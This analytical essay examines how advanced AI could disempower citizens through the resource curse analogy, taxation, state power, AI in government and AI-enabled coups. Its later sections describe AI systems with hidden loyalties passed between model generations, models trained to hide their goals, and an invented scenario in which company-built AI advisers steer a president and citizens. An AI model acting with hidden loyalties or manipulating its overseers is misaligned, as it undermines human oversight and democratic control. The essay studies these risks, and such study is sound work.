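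*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. It estimated how a state's score on a ten-point democracy scale varied with its oil exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. It controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the state's earlier democracy score. A state as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but food and farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its export earnings mostly go to private hands.

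The estimated effect was much smaller in richer countries. In a country of twenty million people with an average income of $800, an oil discovery worth $10 billion a year would lead to a drop of 0.93 points. With an average income of $8,000, the drop would be 0.16 points.

Ross also tested whether low taxes explain the pattern. States that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and taking this into account reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Taxation therefore seems to be part of the explanation, but not most of it. The test is less informative about AI because it combines taxes on people with taxes on company profits, so it cannot show whether it matters that citizens are the ones paying. A state that relied on taxing AI profits would count as heavily taxed even if its citizens paid little.

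A country's history might explain both its reliance on oil and its lack of democracy. To account for this, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with itself over time, using records going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic. Ross's results were vulnerable to the same objection. He reports in a footnote that the effect of oil is not statistically significant when the analysis controls for each country's fixed characteristics.

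Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and at five times the rate of the larger producers. The gap after 1980 remained when Andersen and Ross controlled for fixed differences between countries. They argue that oil began to protect dictators once the nationalisations of the 1970s gave governments control of the money. Until then, a handful of foreign companies had kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries.

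By this reasoning, it matters a great deal who receives the profits from AI. A country whose AI income goes mainly to foreign companies resembles an oil producer before the 1970s, while one that taxes or owns the industry resembles an oil producer after that decade. But Andersen and Ross studied whether dictatorships become democratic, not whether established democracies decay. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

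Norway is the best-known example. Its oil fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway had a stable democracy and a capable, honest civil service before it found oil, and few countries start with those advantages.

Dictatorships have also used similar wealth very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while a small circle around the president kept the wealth. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers' policies reflect the threats they see to their hold on power. If so, rulers' generosity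 depends partly on the public's ability to threaten them, and AI-run security forces could remove that ability.

Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil states still need people to run ports, ministries and armies, and they have reason to develop other industries because the oil may run out. A state with advanced AI and robots might need neither people nor other industries. This extrapolation is plausible, but no oil state provides evidence for it, because none has been able to do without people.

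### Could people live on capital or transfers?

People without wages could live on savings, shares or payments from the state, as many retired people already do. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might keep them comfortable but doubt that they would remain influential. They cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that owning capital does not preserve power during rapid growth. The English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

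Suppose a household's investments grow by 5% a year while the economy grows by 15%. After twenty years, the household is more than two and a half times as rich, but the economy is sixteen times as large, so the household's share of it has fallen to about a sixth of what it was. This relative disempowerment could become absolute if the price of land or energy rose with the economy rather than with the household's savings.

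Drago and Laine reach almost the opposite conclusion about those who already own a lot. At present, a rich investor must find talented people, who are rare, hard to judge and often unwilling to work just for money. AI would let the investor buy talent directly, in as many copies as they could afford. Outsiders could no longer rise through unusual talent. Those who owned capital when AI replaced labour would have a permanent advantage, and people born later might owe their position to a relative who had worked at a company like OpenAI.

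Part of this disagreement is about what people own. The aristocrats' wealth was in land, while growth came from industry. Someone who owned shares across the whole economy and reinvested the returns would have kept up much better. Whether capital protects its owners from AI therefore depends on whether ordinary investors can buy into the fastest-growing companies. It also depends on whether courts uphold owners' claims, and the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have warned that people might become too weak to defend their property rights. Even if capital does protect its owners, most people own too little to be reassured.

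People whose work was no longer needed would have to rely on transfers, such as a universal basic income. Drago and Laine doubt that these would be easy to secure. Many governments are deep in debt, and growth fast enough to pay for a generous income may not arrive until robots can do most physical work. A state that taxed AI heavily to support its citizens could fall behind one that did not. Few states would pay foreigners, so people in countries without AI companies might get nothing. Drago and Laine also cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which concludes that large reductions in inequality have followed war, revolution, state collapse or plague, and almost never a deliberate political choice.

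### Taxing the use of AI

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a token tax to replace some of the lost revenue. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. A 10% token tax would bring the government ten cents for every dollar a customer is billed for using AI. The tax would apply only to final use, so a company that bought AI services to make something else would not pay it.

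Irwin and colleagues use a formula from Korinek and Lockwood (2025) to explain why higher taxes on wages would not be enough. The most a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP, is (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 1 and workers receive 60% of income, the limit is 37.5% of GDP. If workers receive 10%, the limit is about 9%.

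Governments would collect the token tax where customers use AI rather than where AI companies are based, so countries without AI companies could benefit too. Cloud providers, which run the models on their computers, would check the token counts that AI companies reported. If this failed, governments would charge a standard rate based on average use and then, if necessary, examine the model's workings directly. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that people can run models on their own machines, that the tax might discourage innovation, and that countries with powerful AI industries could block it.

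They want such taxes passed soon, before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. In support, they claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child mortality. They do not stress that their proposal would also give the state some reason to keep people solvent, since a tax on final use brings in money only if people can afford AI services. That reason would weaken if companies came to trade mainly with one another, and Irwin and colleagues limit their proposal to the period when humans are still the main consumers.

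Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and restricting the assets AI systems may own. They regard these measures mostly as ways to gain time. The more profit a rule prevents, the greater the incentive to evade it, and countries that limit AI could fall behind those that don't. Drago and Laine put more hope in building AI that makes people more productive, so that institutions continue to need them.

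### Would people let it happen?

Voters could notice what was happening and stop it. Jedlička (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that accounts in which disaster comes gradually, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, describe feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. Jedlička argues that these accounts are based on theories of social systems and neglect theories of conflict, so the societies they describe slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise for and against AI, countries to adopt it at different speeds, and some individuals to resist simply because they feel pushed.

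People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the belief that AGI is near could start a political upheaval before AGI exists. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity. It could lead to effective limits on AI, but also to violence or an emergency government with even more power.

The criticism is partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues say much more about why resistance would fail than about who would resist. But they do consider attempts at correction, and they argue that even where voters are alert, a country that gives up growth to protect its citizens' role may become weaker than its rivals. Researchers disagree about how strong this pressure would be. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* (2025) summarises one exchange. The political scientist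 Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game theory in which citizens' welfare can survive under some conditions, for example when only two states compete. Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests were respected after AGI.

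Voters also have to recognise a loss before they can act on it. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that cultural disempowerment makes itself hard to notice. People notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop counting. But if AI systems write most stories, choose which ones people see and keep them company, people's values may shift too, and they will judge the result by their new values. Sahoo proposes tracking the human share of cultural production, selection and conversation, so that a loss can be detected even if nobody feels it.

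This idea calls for caution because any evidence can be made to fit it. Someone who holds it can read complaints about AI as resistance to disempowerment, and contentment as a sign that AI has captured people's values. Values have always changed with technology, and most people today do not regret holding different values from their great-grandparents. A falling human share of songs or news stories would show that production had changed, but not that people's new preferences were any less their own.

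### Would the loss be permanent?

Kulveit and colleagues claim that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, so they count it as an existential catastrophe. Their main reason is that the usual remedies work only while institutions need people, and AI removes that need. People have overthrown governments by refusing to work, pay taxes or fight. A government that doesn't need their labor, taxes or military service, and can detect a revolt before it starts, is much harder to overthrow.

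Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish the claim that people have little influence now from the claim that they have no realistic means of regaining it. They represent people's influence at a given time by a number *H* between 0 and 1, and the probability that people will keep or regain meaningful influence by *Q*. They offer both as aids to thinking, and there is no agreed method of measuring either.

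The imaginary country above could score low on *H* but high on *Q*. Its citizens may have handed most decisions to AI systems, but they can recover their position if they can still elect a government that replaces those systems and enough people know how to do the work. A country whose ministers still make the decisions today could score high on *H* but low on *Q* if it is closing its training colleges, moving its courts and power grid onto software it cannot replace, and putting its security forces under a system that nobody can overrule.

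On this view, even a very long period of disempowerment does not prove that it is permanent. To show that, someone would have to explain why every realistic route back would stay closed. Kulveit and colleagues explain why several routes would become harder, but not why all of them would close in every country. Haber and Menaldo found some encouraging evidence: most of the 53 resource-reliant states they examined became more democratic in the long run, though Andersen and Ross showed that these states made much less progress toward democracy than others. But those states needed their people throughout. If an AI-run state did not, the earlier changes would be weak evidence that it could change too.

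A government could take practical steps to keep *Q* high without settling how likely the worst case is. It could keep the right to change suppliers, train enough people to run essential services by hand, and occasionally test that they can. These measures cost money every year and help only if something goes wrong, so they are an obvious target for cuts.

### Rich and safe, but without influence

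In Drago and Laine's best case, a world without human work resembles a richer and more unequal Norway. Everyone lives very well on wealth that AI produces, but almost nobody without capital can affect anything beyond their own social circle. Norwegians differ from the people in this scenario because they can vote on what happens to the oil money. Kulveit and colleagues offer a harsher comparison with farm cattle, which depend for food and shelter on systems they neither understand nor influence.

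Losing this kind of influence may not make an individual less autonomous. A single voter in a large country almost never decides an election, and most people have no effect on national policy during their lives. If AI took over such decisions, a gardener with a secure income might still choose what to plant, whom to love and what to believe, and have more time for all of it. Each voter would lose only a tiny share of influence, even though the electorate as a whole would lose nearly all its influence.

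Yet each gardener would also no longer belong to a group that could change the rules if enough of its members wanted to. By Pettit's standard this makes them unfree, like the people under the all-providing AI system, though on Frankfurt and Dworkin's view they could still be fully autonomous. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe even if people remain prosperous, but they acknowledge that this depends on a judgement about which forms of influence matter. The gardeners have lost some autonomy if autonomy includes a share in deciding the terms on which everyone lives. Otherwise, humanity could lose control of its future while everyone remained autonomous.

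## Would advanced AI strengthen the state or weaken it?

A government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes could become much stronger than any government today. It could also become weaker if companies and private groups gain more from AI than it does. Both outcomes are worrying if, as Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), liberty survives only where state and society are both powerful and keep each other in check. By liberty they mean something close to Pettit's freedom from domination, so a person can lose it to a warlord, a landlord or their own family as well as to a government.

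Acemoglu and Robinson plot a country's history as a path on a chart, with the power of society on one axis and the power of the state on the other. Society's power is people's ability to organise, protest, vote and sue. Borrowing Hobbes's name for the state, they call a state that its people cannot restrain a despotic Leviathan, and one too weak to keep order or protect rights an absent Leviathan. A corridor runs between the two, narrow where both powers are small and wider as they grow together. A country stays in the corridor through a kind of race, in which state and society each gain power in response to the other. When the state learns to collect an income tax, for example, citizens demand a say in how it spends the money, and once they have that say they are willing to trust the state with more tasks.

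On this theory, liberty can coexist with a powerful state, but it is in danger when either the state or society gains power faster than the other can match. Technology can cause this imbalance, and it has sometimes favoured society. For example, workers in large factories could organise easily and were hard to suppress.

### Two ways out of the corridor

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It could push a country towards despotism by letting the state see more. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, which is why they keep registers of births, land and income. Police now usually look at camera footage only after someone reports a crime. AI could analyse all of it as it arrives and compare it with records of payments and journeys. The state could then enforce every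 law against everyone who breaks it.

Many laws would become much harsher if AI allowed the state to enforce them perfectly. In 2022, Tesla recalled driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, which is illegal but which human drivers do all the time. Suppose a driver does this 500 times a year, the police catch one case in a thousand, and the fine is $200. On average, the driver pays $100 a year. With perfect enforcement, the driver would pay $100,000, and the fine would have to fall to 20 cents to keep the total at $100. Bullock and colleagues see a possible benefit, since legislators would have to rewrite laws that are tolerable only because the police ignore most offences. But perfect enforcement could also make bad laws harder to change. Campaigners against bans on homosexuality, for example, were able to organise partly because the police did not catch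 everyone who broke the bans.

The absent state could arise if AI spreads faster among private groups than among government agencies. People could use AI to create false identities or build financial structures too complex for tax inspectors to follow. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could also generate more activity than any regulator could monitor. Organisations that coordinate thousands of agents might provide better services than the state, and citizens might then see less reason to obey or fund it.

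A state can also be overbearing towards some people and weak towards others. The US tax authority audits an unusually high share of people who claim a tax credit for low earners, and Black single mothers are especially affected. According to Bullock and colleagues, this is partly because simple software can start and process these audits automatically but cannot handle the complicated tax returns of the rich. They expect more capable AI to narrow the gap, since it could examine the complicated returns and recognise harmless mistakes in simple ones. This would still depend on the government wanting to audit the rich.

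### What is lost when the official is a machine?

Bullock and colleagues examine how AI affects government through the decisions of individual officials, the structure of agencies, and the feedback that citizens give through elections and consultations. Earlier public administration researchers advised governments to automate only simple, repetitive decisions and to leave anything that needs judgement to people. AGI would undermine that advice, because by definition it could exercise judgement as well as an official, and more cheaply. Bullock and colleagues conclude that giving most government tasks to AI would become the default. Many civil servants would then supervise groups of AI agents instead of handling cases.

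Human officials have discretion, or some freedom in how they apply a rule. A benefits officer, for example, can accept a late form because the applicant was in hospital. This matters to people's autonomy because it lets them explain their circumstances to someone who can act on the explanation. But a capable AI system might do this better, since it could spend as long as necessary on each case, at any hour and in any language. Discretion also gives officials power they can abuse, for instance by demanding bribes. If the law lets an AI system take unusual circumstances into account, discretion alone is a fairly weak reason to insist on a human official.

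Officials' ability to refuse orders is harder to replace than their work. On 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at one of the Berlin Wall's crossings, opened the barrier to a crowd without orders from his superiors. An AI official could also refuse orders, but its developers or owners would largely determine which ones, and every copy would tend to refuse the same things. Human refusal is less predictable and not always admirable. In 2015, a county clerk in Kentucky refused to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples after the Supreme Court had ruled that they could marry. Still, a government that needs thousands of people to carry out a policy has to consider whether they will comply.

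People also need someone to appeal to. Bullock and colleagues point out that nobody can punish an AI system as they would a human offender, and that one model used across many agencies could repeat the same harmful decision on a huge scale. If an applicant appeals against a decision, another copy of the same model might review it. On Pettit's view, an appeal that cannot change anything leaves the applicant dominated even if the original decision was correct.

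### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefits fraudsters. Many went into debt, and some lost their homes. An algorithm made only one of the decisions involved, although people often describe the scandal as its work.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to give childcare benefit applications a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they received no explanation of why a score was high. The model therefore influenced whom the authority investigated, while staff decided what parents owed. They did so under an interpretation of the law that required a parent who could not account for a small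 part of the childcare costs to repay the whole benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. In other cases, investigators stopped payments to hundreds of parents only because the parents had used the same childcare agency.

People were involved at every stage, but this did little to protect the parents. The officials had almost no discretion, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned in a 2017 internal memo that the authority had acted unlawfully and should compensate a group of parents, but her superiors did not act on the memo.

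A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. In 2021 the data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. The state promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, but many waited years for a full settlement. In 2024, Palmen became the junior minister in charge of compensation. The scandal suggests that a human official protects people only if the rules leave room for judgement and someone listens to objections. It also shows that journalists, lawyers, members of parliament and the parents themselves could correct the state, though very late.

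### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025, the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Diella had started in January as a chatbot to help people use the government's website. Rama's government said Diella would now manage and award all public contracts, and Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption", The Express Tribune (2025) reported. The idea has an obvious appeal because public contracts have long been a source of scandal in Albania and an AI system cannot take bribes.

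A year later, there was no sign that Diella had awarded any contracts. According to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, the head of the public procurement agency told journalists that the project was still in development and that staff had only just finished its technical specifications. Prosecutors were also investigating the agency that built and runs Diella. They accuse its managers of rigging tenders worth tens of millions of euros for a criminal group in return for bribes. Investigators have found no evidence that anyone used Diella to do this, but the case shows that an AI that can't take bribes is of limited use against corruption if the people who run it are corrupt.

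Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the decrees that gave Rama responsibility for Diella. The court rejected the request in October 2026, and Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) sets out its reasons. The court held that Diella is a data-processing tool, not a minister or an official, and that it has no legal personality or capacity to act independently. Under the ruling, a public body that uses AI remains responsible for the result, must keep the AI under human oversight, and must be able to suspend it if someone may have manipulated the data. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) quotes the court's statement that technology "cannot create, extend, transfer or replace" a public power (in translation). Two dissenting judges would have struck down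 the decrees.

Rama has also announced a second procurement system, called Gjoni, and now says anyone with doubts will be able to check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*. The court's ruling and Rama's promise both give losing bidders someone to hold responsible. But Dutch law also named a responsible authority throughout the benefits scandal, so whether this works will depend on whether officials can explain and overrule the system's recommendations once it is in use.

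### From the official to the whole agency

In a traditional bureaucracy, orders pass down through several levels of staff. In 2002, the Dutch researchers Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers were changing this. Officials who used to deal with citizens in person began to handle cases on a screen, and in some agencies software then took over the cases entirely, which Bovens and Zouridis called a system-level bureaucracy. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to spread this form to work that requires judgement. One vast AI system might run an agency by copying itself as needed, or separate AI agents might fill the existing posts.

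Either arrangement could make government faster and more consistent. It would also leave fewer people between those who give the orders and those who live with the results. Bullock and colleagues argue that if AI systems obey their operators and nobody deliberately builds in ways for others to contribute, a very small number of people will end up making the decisions. (A leader who no longer needs officials to cooperate might also find it easier to seize power.)

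Citizens could use AI to influence the government too. Researchers have experimented with "digital twins", AI models that predict how a particular person would vote on a policy. If a twin matched its owner's views 99% of the time, it could answer hundreds of consultations that the owner has no time to read. But it would probably be least reliable when its owner had changed their mind, or would have after hearing the arguments. Bullock and colleagues also worry that someone could manipulate the twins, and that people who delegate their vote lose a chance to take part in governing themselves.

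### Elections that no longer decide much

Elections could continue while important decisions move elsewhere, leaving representatives to approve choices they cannot assess. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, suggests that this could result from policy myopia, the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, larger problems. Sahoo argues that AI systems that select information to hold people's attention would make this tendency worse. Governments would move money and staff from prevention to emergencies, experts on long-term risks would leave, and the state would rely more on AI because it had fewer people who could do the work. Eventually nobody in government would be able to challenge the AI's recommendations, even if its goals reflected values that the public had since abandoned.

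Suppose a government closes its flood-planning office to pay for relief after a heatwave. When it later needs a flood plan, it asks an AI system. Each decision is reasonable given the one before it, but no one is left who can tell whether the plan is good.

Sahoo supports the argument with a simulation in which human capacity falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Adding registers where citizens can challenge decisions and rules that reserve attention for important problems only delays this to between 25 and 35 years. These figures are not forecasts, because they come from the model's assumptions and not from data on any government. One assumption is that rebuilding lost expertise is too expensive for a government to attempt. Governments sometimes protect long-term work from the news, for instance by making central banks independent. Sahoo proposes extending this approach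 with measures including protected budgets for prevention, limits on the flow of money and influence between business, politics and culture, and a rule that people must deliberate on the most important decisions, even when AI would be faster, to stay in practice.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best-known evidence that AI can strengthen a government against its citizens comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman examined almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 that they found in a global database of news reports. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

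Researchers used changes in the weather to test whether facial-recognition technology reduced unrest. Simply comparing areas with more and less of the technology could have been misleading, because areas that expected trouble might have bought more. Weather affects how much people protest, but nobody can control it. In areas that had already bought a lot of the technology, weather that favoured protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. The purchases also helped the industry. Companies produced about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than in the two years before, including products for commercial customers.

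This evidence is indirect. The news database misses protests that nobody reported, and areas with more cameras may have differed in other ways, such as how they policed crowds. A fall in protests also does not show whether people had become afraid or found another way to complain. China was an autocracy with a large police force long before it bought these systems, so the study suggests that AI can help keep a country outside the corridor, but not that it can push one out.

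*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a later paper by the same researchers, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial-recognition AI from China, especially in years of unrest at home. The pattern did not appear in AI exports from the United States. The buyers' institutions tended to get worse around the time of these purchases, but governments that were already becoming more repressive may have sought the technology.

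Repression can also make AI less useful to a ruler. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma* that people who fear punishment hide their opinions, so a repressive government's data contains less information about what they think. A more capable system might infer opinions from behaviour that people don't think to hide. All of these studies concern AI far less capable than the systems of late 2026, and none shows what happens when AI also replaces police officers and censors.

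### Can anyone measure the corridor?

To show that AI was moving a country out of the corridor, researchers would need to know where the country was. Acemoglu and Robinson describe many national histories but do not plot them on their chart. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) uses four language models to plot the histories of twelve countries, including Britain, China, Chile and Somalia.

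For each decade or so up to 2020, a model listed the events and trends that had affected the state or society. It then rated the power of the state and the power of society from 0 to 10 against a fixed set of descriptions, taking its earlier ratings into account. The exercise cost about $15. The ratings placed most countries where the book would. Britain stayed in the corridor, China and Iran left it for despotism after their revolutions, and Chile left after the coup of 1973 and later returned. Zambia was the exception. Songhori had expected it to have a weak state, but the models placed it in the corridor because of its peaceful changes of government since 1991.

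The models' ratings mostly agreed on when the power of a country's state or society had changed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement was roughly 0.7 for both state and society, but only 0.16 for changes in the Indian state. Songhori also compared one model's ratings with V-Dem, a large database of expert judgements about political systems. Changes in the power of society matched fairly well in some countries, but changes in the power of the state mostly did not. One reason is that the V-Dem measure of state power concerned control of territory, which hardly changes once a state is established.

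This agreement does not show that the ratings are accurate. The models' training data almost certainly included V-Dem's data, as Songhori acknowledges. The instructions for rating countries also named *The Narrow Corridor*, and in a published example about Britain in the 1830s, the model wrote that Acemoglu and Robinson treat the period as a case of balanced growth. The ratings may therefore repeat the book's conclusions instead of testing them. Songhori drew the corridor's edges only as an illustration, so no score marks where liberty ends. A single score for society also cannot show who is free within it. A country could be in the corridor for its majority but under a despotic state for a minority whom the police watch constantly.

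### A more capable state that people can still restrain

AI could also help a country move further up the corridor. A government that processes claims in minutes, explains its decisions in plain language and catches large-scale tax fraud gives people more security and options. If citizens' groups can use similar AI to read budgets, find errors and bring legal challenges, society's power could grow along with the state's. AI may also help large groups deliberate.

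However, a state with excellent AI can still be weak if nobody acts on what the AI finds. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study in which a model correctly identified fraudulent firms, but the tax department responded late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings.

Bullock and colleagues propose several safeguards for states that become stronger. Privacy-enhancing technology can, for example, let an agency confirm that a family's income is below the limit for a benefit without seeing its bank statements. Tools that reveal how an AI system reached a decision would help officials and courts review it. Agencies would combine AI with human administrators who remain accountable to elected politicians, and governments would test new arrangements locally before adopting them nationally. Legislators would revise laws that were never meant for perfect enforcement.

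These measures could work, but governments have to accept them, and those most likely to abuse AI have the least reason to. Privacy technology does not help if the state can demand the data, and a human supervisor with ten thousand decisions to approve each day will not review them properly. The safeguards are most likely to work in countries where courts, journalists and voters can already force a government to keep its promises. Such countries could adopt the safeguards before their agencies lose the staff who know how to work without AI.

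### How much state does a person need?

A woman who wants to leave a violent husband needs police who will come when she calls, a court that can award custody and perhaps a benefit to live on. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that where the state is absent, people often live in a "cage of norms", in which custom and family decide whom they marry and what work they do. A stronger state would make this woman more autonomous. But a state that can find her husband anywhere can also find her, and an official who sympathises with him could tell him where she is.

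How strong the state should be depends partly on what autonomy is. On Raz's account, people need a state that can provide things like schools and safe streets, but tracking everyone's movements adds little to their options. By Pettit's standard, even a very powerful state is acceptable if people can effectively contest what it does to them. On Frankfurt and Dworkin's view, it also matters how the state affects what people want. Someone who knows that cameras record every protest may gradually stop wanting to protest, and it is hard to tell whether that person has changed their mind or has adapted to being watched.

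The corridor describes a balance between two powers, not how much of either a person needs, so it does not settle the question. Most people would probably like the state to be strong in some areas and weak in others, for example good at collecting taxes but bad at tracking critics. In the past, these abilities required different staff, records and equipment, so a country could build one without the other. With general-purpose AI, a government may be able to switch a system from inspecting taxes to tracking critics by changing its instructions.

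## Could a few people or one company end up deciding for everyone?

If a government can redirect its AI systems by changing their instructions, it matters a great deal how many people must agree to the change. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check by letting a leader replace those people with machines. The result would be power concentration, in which a small group gains unchecked power over everyone else. Unlike gradual disempowerment, this outcome may be planned, and it leaves some people firmly in control.

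### Why rulers need other people

Suppose a president wants to cancel an election and needs twenty senior officials and officers to carry out the order. If each is 90% likely to obey, and they decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Real officials watch one another, so the actual chance could be much higher or lower. An officer who expects the others to stay loyal to the constitution has good reason to do the same, which is partly why established democracies almost never have military coups.

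Suppose twenty copies of one AI system hold these posts. Copies tend to decide alike, so if the system is 90% likely to obey, the president's chance of success is about 90%. But if its developers have trained it to refuse unlawful orders, and it does so 99% of the time, the chance is only 1%, lower than it would be with human officials. Using copies of one system removes the variety among officials, so whether AI helps a would-be autocrat depends largely on whom or what the system is designed to obey when a leader's orders conflict with the law.

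### Loyal machines and exclusive access

In a paper from early 2025, Forethought identifies three developments that would make coups more likely: AI workforces that are openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest AI. All three would require AI far more capable than the systems of that time.

Military AI could be made openly loyal to a leader without any secret plan. A country that buys military robots during a crisis might train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Even well-meaning developers would find it hard to settle, because the head of state is often commander-in-chief and can fairly ask that the army's machines take orders, and because the president and the courts may disagree in a constitutional crisis about what the law requires. A robot that always obeys can help overthrow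 a constitution, but many people would be reluctant to let robots overrule an elected leader by deciding for themselves which orders are lawful. Forethought expects leaders to press for obedient AI because it serves their immediate goals, whether or not they ever think of seizing power.

An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve a ministry or an army while working for someone else. Such a system could defeat a country even if that country had openly insisted on AI that puts the law first. Forethought thinks senior executives of leading AI companies are the most likely to benefit. As AI takes over the work of building new AI, one generation of systems could pass a loyalty on to the next, with few human staff left to notice. Researchers have already trained models to hide their goals, though in 2025 these demonstrations were crude and easy to detect. Detection will improve too,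 but whether it keeps up depends partly on whether outside auditors get enough access and have AI roughly as good as that of the company they are auditing.

Exclusive access could be dangerous even if governments and armies hardly used AI. When many groups have powerful AI, they can keep one another in check. But Forethought expects the number of leading projects to shrink as costs rise, as AI speeds up the research of whoever is ahead, and as governments merge projects for security. Access could also narrow inside each project. A company may be acting responsibly when it withholds a dangerous model from the public, and then from most of its staff, but its chief executive could still demand unrestricted use. By then, AI may have replaced the researchers who now share that access. In the extreme case, one person would have millions of AI advisers that nobody else could consult.

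A coup leader normally has to keep rewarding the people who helped. With a loyal AI workforce, the leader could dismiss even close allies, and strikes would no longer bring the country to a halt. Potential allies who understand this have a reason not to help. No AI-enabled coup has happened, so the case rests on reasoning about incentives. There is ample historical evidence that rulers have depended on cooperation, but no precedent for judging how far one AI project could pull ahead of the rest.

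### Elections that stay in place

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes a slower route in which a few people gain wealth, AI workforces and influence over information while elections continue.

Power is already very unequal. By Hadshar's figures, more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, the three richest men together have more than $1 trillion, and nearly six billion people have no free and fair elections in their country. But over two billion people live in electoral democracies, global income inequality is falling, and no country accounts for more than about a quarter of world GDP. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in $680 billion a year, equal to about 0.6% of world GDP. Its actual share is smaller, because revenue includes what Walmart pays its suppliers, while GDP counts only the value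 each business adds.

AI could let one company become much larger. About half of world GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. A company that collected just 2% of that sum for AI labour would take in $1 trillion a year, well above Walmart's revenue. A country could also outgrow the rest of the world. If one produced a fifth of world output and grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would produce half of world output after six years and 99% after 26. Hadshar doubts that it would be so simple, because the country would have to stop its technology from spreading, give up gains from trade, and start with more than half of world output.

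Wealth on this scale could make elections matter less without abolishing them. In Hadshar's invented example, an American company called Apex AI builds a system in 2029 that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, merges the country's AI development under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. A few years later, the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models, produced with Apex's systems, predict collapse if the president goes ahead. When citizens ask their own AI assistants, which mostly run on the two companies' models, the assistants defend the merger, and the president drops the proposal.

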